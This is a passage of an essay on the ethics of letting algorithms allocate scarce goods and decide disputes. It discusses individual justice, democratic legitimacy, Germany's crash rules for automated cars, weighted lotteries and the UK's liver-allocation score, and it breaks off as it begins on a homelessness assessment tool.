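Nadia, an invented applicant, is waiting for a council flat. The council's form covers her income, household, health and time on the list, and whether she has refused an offer. She refused one because the flat was on the landing where her son was killed, but the form has no space for the reason. Although she has nowhere else to live, the council's model ranks her near the bottom, because most people who refused offers in the past turned out to have somewhere else.

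Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, defends what he calls individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from other cases. Applied to Nadia, the argument is:

1. What Nadia should get depends on the strength of her own claim.
2. The model scores her by how people with the same recorded features fared.
3. Some facts that bear on her claim are not among those features.
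4. Only a person who looks into her case can notice such a fact and see why it matters.
5. So a person should decide her case.

Many people are drawn to this argument, as pupils in England were in 2020 when a model used their schools' past results to set their exam grades. But people generalise too, as Huq noted of officials and Frederick Schauer argued at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). An official who believes Nadia and understands why she couldn't live on that landing is drawing on what she knows about grief, most of which she learned from other people, so she is still relying on a generalisation, though a better one.

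The reply is that the official could choose the better one *after* hearing the story, whereas whoever designed the form had to decide in advance which facts would matter. The council can add a box for bereavement, which will solve Nadia's problem, but the next applicant's decisive fact will be something else. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* describes Hannah Arendt's similar idea that judging a particular thing well involves imagining how other people would see it from where they stand. The official does this when she pictures the landing as Nadia sees it.

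This argument works well against forms and scores, including published ones, because even a perfectly transparent score doesn't take account of Nadia's reason. It works less well against a language model, which can read her letter, so Premise 4 may be false of such a system. The model might still give the letter the wrong weight, but researchers can test that, and if it did well, the argument would provide no further objection to using it.

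As with appeals over a waiting list, moving Nadia up means that an absent family loses the flat, and they too may have had a reason that the form had no box for. Giving one applicant individual attention is unfair to the rest unless they all get it, and a council with thousands on its list can hardly afford that. A court is in a better position because the person who stands to lose is present and can speak.

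Officials also differ in what they notice. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) report the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that this is a strength, because officials with different moral dispositions correct and complement one another, and the office as a whole responds to more than any one of them would. People who complain about noise call the same variation error. Zacka's view is plausible for an office where colleagues discuss hard cases or where a refused applicant can see someone else. But if Nadia meets only one official, the decision is much more like a lottery for her, because she gets the benefit of only that official's disposition.

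### The right to rule

If Romeo owes Abram 20, a court can order Romeo to pay, but a stranger who happens to know about the debt can't. Knowing the right answer doesn't give someone the authority to impose it, so even a highly accurate program might lack that authority.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, develops this from an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. Suppose good outcomes are what make public decisions legitimate, and suppose some people know better than others which outcomes are good. Then it seems that those people should be in charge. Estlund resists the conclusion, because people who live under a rule must be able to understand and accept the reasons for it, and the experts' reasons may be beyond them. Danaher thinks algorithms raise the same problem more sharply. His own argument has two premises:

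1. Legitimate public decisions must leave room for people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces that room.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of a warehouse where Amazon has used a program to assign each new item to any shelf with space, so unrelated products end up side by side. The method saves space and time, and the workers know what it is for, but none of them could find anything without the program. He fears that public offices will gradually reach the same condition through a series of sensible improvements. He thinks it would not be enough to tell taxpayers that a system picks out likely tax evaders. They should be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they needn't follow every line of code.

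Secrecy and the opacity of learned models make it hard to build systems that people can understand. Danaher also points to the way programmers build new systems on top of old ones, until no single person understands the whole.

Seth Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about power: what it is used for, how it is used, and who is using it. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others. He argues that officials owe explanations to the whole political community, because citizens must be able to tell whether officials have the authority to use their power and are using it properly. The council would therefore have to explain its model to the public, including people who have never applied for a flat, and not only to Nadia in a private letter.

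For courts, the case for human judges depends largely on what the rule of law means. The law-review article *Can Should Computers Replace Judges* examines whether law can ever decide cases in spite of a judge's personal inclinations, and proposes to test this by considering whether a computer could do the judge's work. If the rule of law meant only that the law settles each case, a flawless program would serve it best. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, John Tasioulas (2023) argues that the process matters as well as the output, and that litigants should have explanations, someone who answers for the decision, and a relationship of reciprocity with the person judging them. This shows what people might lose if a machine replaced a judge, though he does not think it proves that a machine could never properly do so.

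Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, thinks the worry about opacity is exaggerated. People often follow guidance they can't check. A child who avoids the stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns. Patients trust doctors, and courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining the reasoning, perhaps because they lack the expertise. Ferreira would judge an inscrutable process by whether it achieves its purpose.

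That is persuasive for medical advice, but it doesn't carry over to competing claims. The child and her parents both want her not to get burnt, whereas two patients who need the same liver want different outcomes and would disagree about what counts as a good one. Nobody could check the outcome without first knowing the criteria. Ferreira also assumes that the process succeeds and that its ends are worthwhile, which is a lot to assume about a ranking that somebody is disputing.

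A better objection to the argument from authority is that people can authorise a machine. Moor distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Voters give that power to a president, and they could give it to a computer. If a legislature debates a formula in public and votes for it, it has authorised the resulting rankings, and Abram has no more reason to complain about the formula than about any other statute. But legislators have to know what they are authorising, which is possible with a short list of weights but not with a model whose weights nobody chose.

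The argument from authority thus allows open formulas that a public body has properly adopted, but rules out opaque ones and any that an agency bought and started using without consulting anyone. Danaher is cautious about how far to resist algorithmic decisions. He accepts that algorithms often predict better than experts, and he takes seriously, without endorsing it, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that minorities may be safer when officials have less discretion. Some loss of understanding might be worth accepting for these benefits, though Danaher insists that it is a loss.

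### Lives and rules

The last argument is about killing, and Germany has written part of it into law. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving, including two on crashes in which somebody will die whatever the car does.

According to the commission's eighth rule, engineers can't program a choice between one human life and another beyond ethical question, because so much depends on the actual situation. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later decide she was not to blame in those circumstances. The commission thought nobody could turn such a judgement, made afterwards about one driver, into a general instruction written beforehand. Its ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or setting one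 victim off against another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be acceptable, but those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had reasoned in a similar way in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner full of passengers. Put as an argument:

1. Nobody may kill one person as a means of saving others, however many there are.
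2. In a crash, an automated car follows instructions that people wrote in advance.
3. Instructions that select a victim make that person's death a means of saving the others.
4. So nobody should write such instructions.

The critic answers that the car's behavior will still affect who dies, even if its program contains no rule for choosing between people. A car that always brakes in its own lane is also following an instruction, and it will sometimes kill three people where swerving would have killed one.

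Defenders of braking in lane can say that it doesn't single anyone out, because the engineers didn't choose who would happen to be in front. They can also distinguish a general policy of reducing injuries from sacrificing a bystander. Before a journey, nobody knows whether she will be the passenger or the pedestrian, so a policy that reduces injuries overall can lower everybody's risk. This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker when the engineers know that a policy shifts danger from passengers, who buy the cars, to pedestrians.

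In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must put human life above property and animals. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The statute does not mention the number of people at risk. It also does not reserve the decision for a human driver, because the vehicle has none. The commission had doubted whether anyone could standardise these choices, but the legislators standardised part of them and left the rest open.

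None of this applies directly to kidneys. Every patient on the list is already in danger, and a surgeon who gives a kidney to one of them does not kill another in order to save the first. The commission distinguished sacrificing someone from saving as many people as possible when all are already under threat, and its members did not fully agree on the second problem.

The ban on personal features is harder to set aside. Applied to transplants, it would rule out considering age and physical condition, and so most medical prognosis, which the American Medical Association's ethics code expressly allows. One can defend treating the two cases differently, because a patient's condition is evidence of how much a kidney will help her, while a pedestrian's arthritis has no bearing on her claim not to be run over. That defence justifies considering blood type and heart disease, but it less clearly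 justifies preferring the young because they are young.

The German argument is directed against rules written in advance, whether people or machines apply them. It would also rule out a printed card that told human drivers whom to hit. The human driver is treated leniently only because she had half a second to react. The Seattle committee had time to deliberate, so it couldn't have used that excuse.

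### Offices that work like machines

Max Weber, the sociologist who gave the classic account of bureaucracy, compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine, partly as praise. As Schmitz and Bryson explain, his ideal official carries out an order exactly as if he agreed with it. He gives up much of his discretion, and in return he takes little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Citizens also benefit because they can see that the office is carrying out the laws their representatives passed.

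Weber's official can hear Nadia's story and sympathise, but if a refusal sets her back a year under the rule, he can't change that. The arguments from answerability and individual attention therefore count against him as much as against the software. So does the argument from authority, if his agency's rules have become so complicated that nobody outside it can follow them. Arendt attacked the rule of bureaucracy long before anyone worried about algorithms, and *Old Facts, New Beginnings* concedes that algorithms might be said only to strengthen tendencies she had already criticised. Only the argument from role reversal still favours the official, because he, unlike a program, can lose his own flat and stand in the same queue.

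Few real officials are as obedient as Weber's ideal, which weakens the objection that if we put up with bureaucracies, we can put up with machines. Schmitz and Bryson note that no one can write instructions for every case, so officials have to interpret, and that some of them question orders or report wrongdoing. A clerk might hear about the landing and leave the box for refused offers empty. She would have given Nadia the attention that the form did not allow for, but she would have broken the rule in private, without telling the family next on the list, and a different clerk could do the same for a friend.

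## Positions in between: people set the values, people hear appeals, or chance decides close cases

The clerk who left Nadia's box empty had to break the rule in private, because her office gave her no open way to make an exception. Many proposals for automated decisions try to provide an open way by dividing the work. People might choose the criteria and leave the ranking to a program, or let the program decide and then hear appeals. An office could also draw lots when two claims are too close to rank.

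### People choose the weights and a program applies them

This arrangement offers something to both sides. Moor wanted people to keep the decisions about which values come first, and Huq excluded questions of priority from what he would hand to a machine. If a public body debates a set of weights and adopts them, people have answered those questions, and the program still treats like cases alike. (Whether real weights came about through that kind of debate is another matter.)

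*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes such a division for humanitarian aid. Aid from donor governments fell by 23.1% in 2025, and Nowak thinks nobody can now rank so many households by hand. In this design, a program ranks the households, predicts how different kinds of help would affect them and fits the plans to a budget. People set the weights and can veto a result or ask for the reasons. The program may build a queue for people to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own".

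Nowak wants the weights to reflect the judgement of many cultures. In a planned study, participants will work through 27 dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone, and the model will infer from their choices how much weight they give each of seven criteria. So far Nowak has trained it only on simulated people, whose values Nowak set in advance, and it ranked the seven criteria correctly. The method can therefore recover the kind of values it was designed to find, but it has not yet produced any evidence about what real people think is fair.

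In a trial of the whole system on 400,000 invented households, with a budget of $12 million, only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores got any help. The program compared possible plans by how much weighted need each would remove per dollar, rather than giving out aid in order of moral score. The formula gives the same credit for closing a given proportion of a family's shortfall whether two people benefit or eight. Closing it takes more money for a large family, so the program favoured small ones. One household, ranked 281st, lacked 97% of what it needed for basic monthly spending but got nothing, because those basics cost $272 a month. Another, ranked 221,544th, was less than 6% short and got a grant, because $40 was enough to close the gap.

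Results like these are the most serious threat to the division of labour. The weights do not determine whether money should go where need is greatest or where a dollar removes the most need, or whether eight people count for more than two. The part of the program that was supposed only to apply the weights made those choices, and they decided who got help. Even units can matter, because a formula that gives one point per unit of waiting time counts waiting twelve times as much in months as in years. Nowak acknowledges the problem and writes that a programme that finds the pattern unacceptable would need to add an explicit constraint.

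The best reply is that people should approve the ranking as well as the weights. Before adopting the formula, a panel could look at how it ranks those two households and decide whether it wants that result. Checking a few dozen such cases would probably have exposed the bias against large families. But a panel can't foresee every pattern, and if it keeps adjusting the weights until it likes the names at the top, it is choosing between people again.

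### A low place in the queue

In the same trial, 272,508 households had a shortfall and 109,650 got a plan. The program rejected none of the other 162,858, but it had only four dollars of its budget left.

Whether that is a rejection depends on what the households had a claim to and how fast the queue moves. Someone who is 40th in line for a flat, in a town where ten come free each month, will wait about four months. A family that needs food this winter and reaches the front in spring has lost what it had a claim to. The Seattle committee's three losing candidates would have died even if it had told them they were still in the queue.

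Unlike a family that has been refused, a family ranked low still has a claim. It may get help if more money arrives, and a formula that adds points for waiting will move it up in the meantime. But a refusal usually comes with a dated letter and somebody to complain to, while a family in 200,000th place may have no decision to challenge. If so, the ban on rejecting people has left it worse off.

The ban is valuable for eligibility because it would stop a program from striking the Arroyos off a list over a supposed criminal record. It does much less for allocation, especially if officials read the queue from the top and stop when the money runs out. They would then check the people about to benefit and never see the file of anyone the program had overlooked. An agency that took the rule seriously would treat every household whose turn won't come in time as refused, give it reasons, and have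 someone read at least a sample of those files.

### Machine first, person on appeal

A council that can't afford to interview 10,000 applicants may be able to afford to interview 500. If software decides all the cases and officials hear the 500 people who object, the officials spend their time on cases where someone thinks there was a mistake and can say what it was. Nadia could tell someone about the landing, and that person could change the result, which is what answerability seemed to require.

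Huq doubted that the right people appeal, and this is more worrying than an occasional careless reviewer. Suppose a program wrongly refuses a benefit to 1,000 people. Half of them know someone who understands the system, and 60% of that half appeal, compared with 10% of the others. Even if the reviewers correct every mistake that is appealed, only 350 people get their money. Of the 650 who don't, 450 come from the half without help.

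These appeals satisfy more claims and leave nobody worse off than before, so it would be perverse to abolish them for this reason. But people with equal claims now fare differently because of whom they know, and on a waiting list, those who don't appeal also fall behind those who do.

Appeals can also go wrong in disputes between two parties when only one side uses them. For example, a program might decide rent disputes and get one in ten wrong, in either direction, while a judge who hears appeals afresh gets only one in twenty wrong. A property company appeals whenever it loses, and its tenants never do.

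| | Program alone | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings in 1,000 disputes where the tenant is right | 100 | 145 |
| Wrong rulings in 1,000 disputes where the company is right | 100 | 5 |

The company appeals all 900 of its deserved losses, and the judge mistakenly reverses 45 of them. It also appeals its 100 undeserved losses, and the judge corrects 95. Total errors fall from 200 to 150. The judge is more accurate than the program and favours nobody, yet a tenant who is in the right is now more likely to lose than if there had been no judge.

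An agency can reduce these effects. When an appeal exposes a fault in the data, the agency can look for other cases with the same fault and correct them too, which helps people who never appealed. It can also send reviewers a random sample of uncontested decisions. The sample would give a fair estimate of how often the program is wrong, whereas the success rate of appeals would not, because people choose whether to appeal. Courts could automatically review rulings against parties without a lawyer. These measures cost money, which reduces the savings that made the arrangement attractive. They also work only if reviewers really reconsider each case, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, may prevent that.

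### Broome's case for lotteries

When two claims are equally good, neither better weights nor a better appeal will show who should win. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney and a doctor simply gives it to one of them, the other's claim has counted for nothing. If the doctor tosses a coin, the loser at least had the same chance. Broome calls that chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim, the next best thing to getting the kidney.

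Piller explains that a lottery is only next best because it treats equal claims equally in the chances it gives, but not in the result. It is therefore fairer than picking a winner outright but less fair than giving the kidney to nobody. Piller's example is children who can't agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win the draw. On Broome's theory, they have a valid point about fairness.

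The theory appeals mainly because it explains why a lottery seems better than simply choosing. If two outcomes are equally good, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer a coin toss to picking either one. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, judged the utilitarian approach inadequate for this problem.

Broome then takes a more controversial step. If equal claims call for equal chances, he argues, it is implausible that a claim only slightly weaker should get no chance at all. So the chances should vary with the strength of the claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn this into a procedure that a program can follow. Each person's chance is her score divided by the sum of all the scores:

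$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

Two patients with scores of 71 and 70 would have chances of 50.4% and 49.6%. If there are several kidneys, the program draws one winner, removes her from the list, and recalculates the chances for the next draw.

This formula makes sense only if a score of zero means no claim at all. A third patient who scores 61 would have a 30% chance against the other two. Subtracting 60 from everyone's score leaves 11, 10 and 1, which keeps the ranking the same but cuts her chance to below 5%. Designers who only wanted a ranking had no reason to care where zero was. Jain and colleagues answer a related worry, that nobody can calculate the strength of claims, by pointing out that every method of allocation has to compare people somehow. But a weighted lottery requires knowing how much stronger one claim is than another, while a ranking requires knowing only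 which is stronger.

### Scores of 71 and 70

Jain and colleagues also argue from error. A model predicts the strength of a claim from incomplete data, so a small difference between two scores may mean very little. Suppose each score equals the true strength of the claim plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and nobody knows anything else about the patients. Given scores of 71 and 70, the true difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+5^2} \approx 7.07$. The probability that the patient with 70 really has the stronger claim is

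$$\Phi\left(\frac{-1}{7.07}\right) \approx 0.44,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With a gap of ten points the probability would be 8%, and with twenty points about 0.2%. Errors that affect both patients equally would cancel out and make the order more reliable than this. Even so, software that ranks patients to 15 decimal places will often be separating people whose order it can't know.

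However, uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. Always picking the patient with 71 selects the stronger claim 56% of the time, while tossing a coin does so half the time. Jain and colleagues suggest that the benefit a lottery seems to give up may be illusory, but in this example it is real, though small. The reason to accept even a small loss has to come either from Broome's view that the patient with 70 should have a chance or from what happens when similar decisions repeat.

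The argument from repetition is probably the stronger one for jobs and housing. If ten landlords use the same score and each accepts the top quarter of the same applicants, all ten will reject the same three quarters. If the applicants have equal claims and each landlord draws lots separately, only about 6% will miss out every time, because $0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, use the same supplier of hiring software. Early luck can also compound, since good treatment in the past may give a patient a better prognosis when the next scarce treatment comes along.

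Inconsistent officials already spread outcomes around to some extent. Jain and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute for a designed lottery, because officials' prejudices can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups, while a designed lottery bases people's chances on their claims.

### What happens to the better claim

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. In a version of this objection that Jain and colleagues discuss, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 1% chance. If the second patient won the draw, few people would think the first had been treated fairly. Less extreme cases are just as troubling, and the patient with the weaker claim wins them much more often. If two patients score 80 and 40, the one with the lower score wins one time in three, and the other, whose claim is twice as strong, may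 die.

Broome can answer that fairness isn't everything. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to decide, but that one should save the five without tossing a coin because that does so much more good. A hospital might likewise give the kidney to the patient with 80 and admit that this was somewhat unfair to the other. That avoids the bad result, but the hospital can then no longer tell from the theory when to hold a lottery, since that depends on how much good outweighs how much fairness.

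Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, would restrict lotteries further. He argues that a fair chance matters only when the possible outcomes are equally fair. The patient with 80 then gets the kidney because that is the fairer outcome, with no appeal to the greater good. This view handles large gaps well but is less convincing when the scores are 71 and 70. Picking the patient with 71 is slightly more likely to give the fairer outcome, and on a strict reading that slight advantage always takes priority over giving both patients a chance. Lotteries would then almost never happen in practice, however uninformative the scores were.

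As a compromise, Jain and colleagues propose drawing lots only near the cut-off. If a quarter of applicants can get help, the top eighth receive it automatically, and the next quarter of applicants enter a weighted lottery for the remaining places. They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, ranking unemployed people by their predicted chance of still being out of work after a year. When the top quarter were chosen outright, the predictions were correct for 63% of those selected. The partial lottery lowered that share by only 0.8%. In separate simulations with more than two decision-makers, lotteries that caused a 2% loss of this kind reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

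Under the partial lottery, a person's chance still jumps from zero just below the band to about a half just inside it. But that is a smaller jump than from zero to certainty, and the patient with 80 no longer risks losing to the patient with 40. For allocation, this seems the best answer to the objection that lotteries disregard the better claim, provided that the band is no wider than the error in the scores justifies and that outsiders can check the draw.

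None of this applies to adjudication. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials because a court must judge each defendant separately, not against other defendants. A court must also judge Abram's claim that Romeo owes him 20 on its own. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the court needs a rule about who has to prove the debt, and a coin toss would not show whether Romeo owed the money.

A lottery near the cut-off also can't help people whose scores are badly wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest a separate draw for applicants whose records resemble few others in the data, since the model has little basis for scoring them. That would catch some mistakes, but a patient who should score 71 may score 40 because the formula measures the wrong thing about everyone like her. With a score that low and a record that resembles many others, she won't be in either draw.

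## Does the score measure the claim? Donor livers and housing for homeless people

If a patient scores 40 when her claim deserves 71, the remedy depends on why the score is wrong. The formula may make a wrong prediction, such as that she will live two years without treatment when she has two months. It may use a wrong proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. For example, it may predict her lifespan perfectly but miss the constant pain she has been in for three years, because nobody measured pain. Or its designers may have had a wrong aim. If they wanted to get as many years of life as possible from each organ, but owed it to patients to help the worst off first, she will rank too low even when the formula works as they intended.

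Critics have alleged all three faults in two very different systems. One is the statistical model, fitted to thousands of past patients, that the United Kingdom uses to allocate donor livers. The other is a short questionnaire that ranked homeless people for housing in much of North America.

### How the UK offers a liver

Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has offered most livers from brain-dead donors through one national list. Before that, each liver went to a transplant centre according to where the donor was, and the centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*).

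The current rules are in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). A liver from an adult donor goes first to several priority groups, such as patients in sudden liver failure. If none of them takes it, a computer chooses at random between two lists. There is a 90% chance that it picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. There is a 10% chance that it picks the list for "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, where the usual measure of severity says little about how ill someone is. Patients on the variant list get offers in order of waiting time. On the main list, the program works through these steps:

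1. It removes patients who weigh over 20 kg more or less than the donor and applies the blood-group rules.
2. For each remaining patient, it predicts how much of the next five years she would live without a transplant.
3. It predicts how much of five years she would live after a transplant with this particular liver.
4. It subtracts the first figure from the second. The difference is her Transplant Benefit Score.
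5. It ranks the patients by score, and staff offer the liver to the patient at the top. Her centre has 45 minutes to reply, and if it declines, the offer goes to the next patient.

The predictions use sixteen facts about the patient, including her age, her disease, several blood tests, whether she is in hospital and, if she has cancer, the number and size of her tumours. They also use six facts about the donor, including age, diabetes and cause of death. A patient therefore has a different score for every liver. The program calculates the score in days, to five decimal places, so it can separate two patients by less than a second of predicted life. If they still tie, the patient with the lower registration number ranks higher.

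Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped bypass the score and go to the local centre, whose doctors choose a patient. These livers carry about twice the risk of failing after transplant.

### Five years or a lifetime

The score depends on a time limit. Let $S_T(t)$ be the probability that a patient is alive $t$ years after a transplant, and $S_L(t)$ the probability that she is alive after $t$ years on the list without one. Adding up these probabilities over five years gives the expected time alive within that period, so the score is

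$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_T(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_L(t)\,dt.$$

*National Liver Offering Scheme*, a November 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, confirms the five-year limit for both predictions. No patient can score more than five years, however long they would live with the new liver, and a patient who would probably survive five years without a transplant scores close to zero.

Two invented patients show how much this matters. All figures are expected years of life.

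| | Patient aged 35 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, no transplant | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Next five years, transplant | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| **Gain over five years** | **0.7** | **2.7** |
| Whole life, no transplant | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Whole life, transplant | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **26.0** | **11.4** |

The older patient gets the liver under the five-year rule, and the younger one would get it if the program counted whole lives. The predictions are accurate in both cases, but survival data can't show how many years the program should count.

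A 2024 modelling study suggests that real patients resemble the invented ones. It combined the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh with synthetic data and calculated the model's predictions. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, against 706 for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same in both groups, at 1,599 days for the older and 1,573 for the younger, but predicted survival without one was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. So although the score is named for benefit, the difference between old and young comes almost entirely from how soon they are predicted to die without a transplant.

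Someone who thinks the sickest should come first may accept that. Counting whole lives also has drawbacks, since it would often give a liver to a 35-year-old who could safely wait instead of a 65-year-old with a month to live. The five-year limit is tolerable if patients' only claim is to be saved from an early death on the waiting list. But if they have a claim to a reasonably long life, as in Piller's example, the limit leaves out most of what the younger patient stands to lose.

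Both calculations also compare a transplant today with no transplant at all, which is not the choice most patients face. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) shows that between 59% and 74% of adults who joined the list in each period since 2018 had a transplant within a year. For them, the alternative to this liver was usually a later one. Giving today's liver to the 65-year-old may save both patients if the 35-year-old can wait six months without harm, but perhaps not if waiting would make her too ill to survive the operation. A score that compared a transplant now with one later would address this, but it would have to predict the supply of livers as well as the course of the disease.

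### Fewer deaths and longer waits

The designers chose the score after testing it on past patients whose records they hadn't used to build it. Allen and colleagues simulated who would have received livers if patients were ranked by predicted survival on the list, by predicted survival after transplant, or by the difference between the two. They judged the difference best, based on deaths on the list and years of life. They later compared the scheme's first two years with the period before it. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (p<0.0001), patients lived longer from the day they joined the list (p=0.005), and survival after transplant got no worse.

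That is good evidence that the scheme met its own objectives early on, but it comes from the people who designed the scheme, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from other changes in care. In the monitoring report, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before 2018 and ranged from 6% to 12% in the periods since. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the 12% doesn't show that the score stopped working, but the early improvement didn't hold in every period.

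Some of the gain seems to have come from disadvantaging younger patients. TechInformed, a technology news site, summarised a BBC report that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The site gave the later gap as 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another, so the gap grew, but by how much is uncertain. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients would not die immediately but were visibly deteriorating, which made a successful transplant less likely.

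A defender can point out that the death rate on the list evened out across age groups after 2018. A longer wait is a smaller loss than a death, so if older patients used to die more often while waiting, moving livers towards them corrected an imbalance. The critics reply that the Edinburgh patients were equally ill at every age, with a median of 56 for both groups on the UK's standard severity scale. But that scale uses blood tests and ignores age, so it can't show whether a 65-year-old is more likely to die than a 35-year-old with the same result, though she may well be. The more telling finding is that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was too mild to meet the ordinary minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger ones had to become severely ill first.

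Doctors have been working around the score. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in young adults. Its September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, calls the livers that centres allocate themselves "a lifeline", because clinicians can use them to help patients whom the formula leaves waiting. The clinicians make up for what the formula misses, much as the housing clerk did for Nadia, though they do it openly and within the rules. But these are the livers with twice the risk of failure, so some younger patients get off the waiting list by accepting a worse organ.

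### Predictions that made no sense

The statisticians had to predict survival without a transplant from the records of patients who mostly received one. Doctors used to give livers to the sickest patients first, so those patients' records end shortly before many of them would have died. Treating them as ordinary dropouts would make waiting look safer than it is. The methods paper describes a correction that gives extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, and reports that it produced wide margins of error. Few people were still waiting after two years, so the statisticians later had to estimate the rest of the survival curve from other registries and existing data.

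The original model included the year in which a patient joined the list, so the designers had to assign a year to patients who joined after the data ended in 2012. They used the earliest year they had, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. For patients without cancer, 2006 was also the year with the highest estimated risk of death. Using 2011 for everybody would have cut their estimated risk by about half and multiplied that of cancer patients by two and a half, although the cancer estimate was very uncertain. Using 2012 would have changed the two groups' risks little relative to each other. A cancer patient's place in the queue could therefore depend heavily on the designers' choice of year, which was unrelated to her tumour.

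The committee that monitored the scheme noticed that few cancer patients were getting offers. The problem reached a wider audience in March 2023, when Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) called for transparency in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. An exchange of letters followed, including a reply that July by Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023), *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. By then, NHS Blood and Transplant had updated its estimates (in October 2022) using data from several thousand more patients, and the working group had agreed to assign new patients to the most recent group of years.

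The update introduced a new anomaly. In the methods paper's revised model for patients without cancer, a hospital inpatient had about 45% less risk of dying on the list than an otherwise similar patient at home. Hospital care is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Perhaps the sickest inpatients got transplants before they could die, and the model didn't correct for this enough. The working group had agreed to keep statistically significant factors, so it kept this one. In May 2023, after a discussion in the monitoring committee, NHS Blood and Transplant set the factor's weight to zero.

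Both repairs needed people who knew enough medicine to recognize an absurd result. A patient could hardly have done this from her own score, because she would also have needed to know how the formula treated people unlike her. Publishing the coefficients is worthwhile even if most patients never read them, mainly because it lets outside doctors look for absurd results.

### What the patients asked for

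Corrections of this kind don't answer the complaints in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups to the scheme's five-year review. The groups accept that fewer people have died on the list. They object that the five-year limit, which the designers adopted because they lacked longer-term data, underestimates the benefit to younger people. They also object that the score ignores how patients live while they wait. One patient, 39 at transplant, waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except sleep on the sofa: "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, 27 at transplant, had planned suicide in case life on the list got any worse.

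These complaints are about using days alive as a proxy for need. Both patients survived, and the model may have predicted that correctly. But if quality of life is part of what makes a need serious, as the American Medical Association's criteria assume, days alive are a poor measure of need.

The official review accepted much of this, judging by the draft recommendations that PSC Support discusses. These call for a simpler score based on need, with measures beyond the standard severity scale, possibly including quality of life. The new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients should have a tool for calculating their priority and a way to appeal against it, and the appeals process should start immediately. The charity also complains that changes advisory groups agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

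NHS Blood and Transplant has so far made only some of the changes it promised. It now gives people with acute-on-chronic liver failure priority over patients ranked by the score. The British Liver Trust says that these patients are often young adults and that 70% of them used to die within 28 days. The policy in force since October 2025 still ranks most other patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, with age among the sixteen facts. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, from November 2025, lists ongoing work on the likely impact of the recommendations. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that its implementation would be led by Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the "implausible output" letter.

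### Seventeen points for a home

American communities that receive federal money to address homelessness must use a standard assessment to decide whom to help first, but they can choose which one. For years the most common was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which communities in Canada also used. OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions released it in 2013. An outreach worker could complete it with someone in a few minutes.

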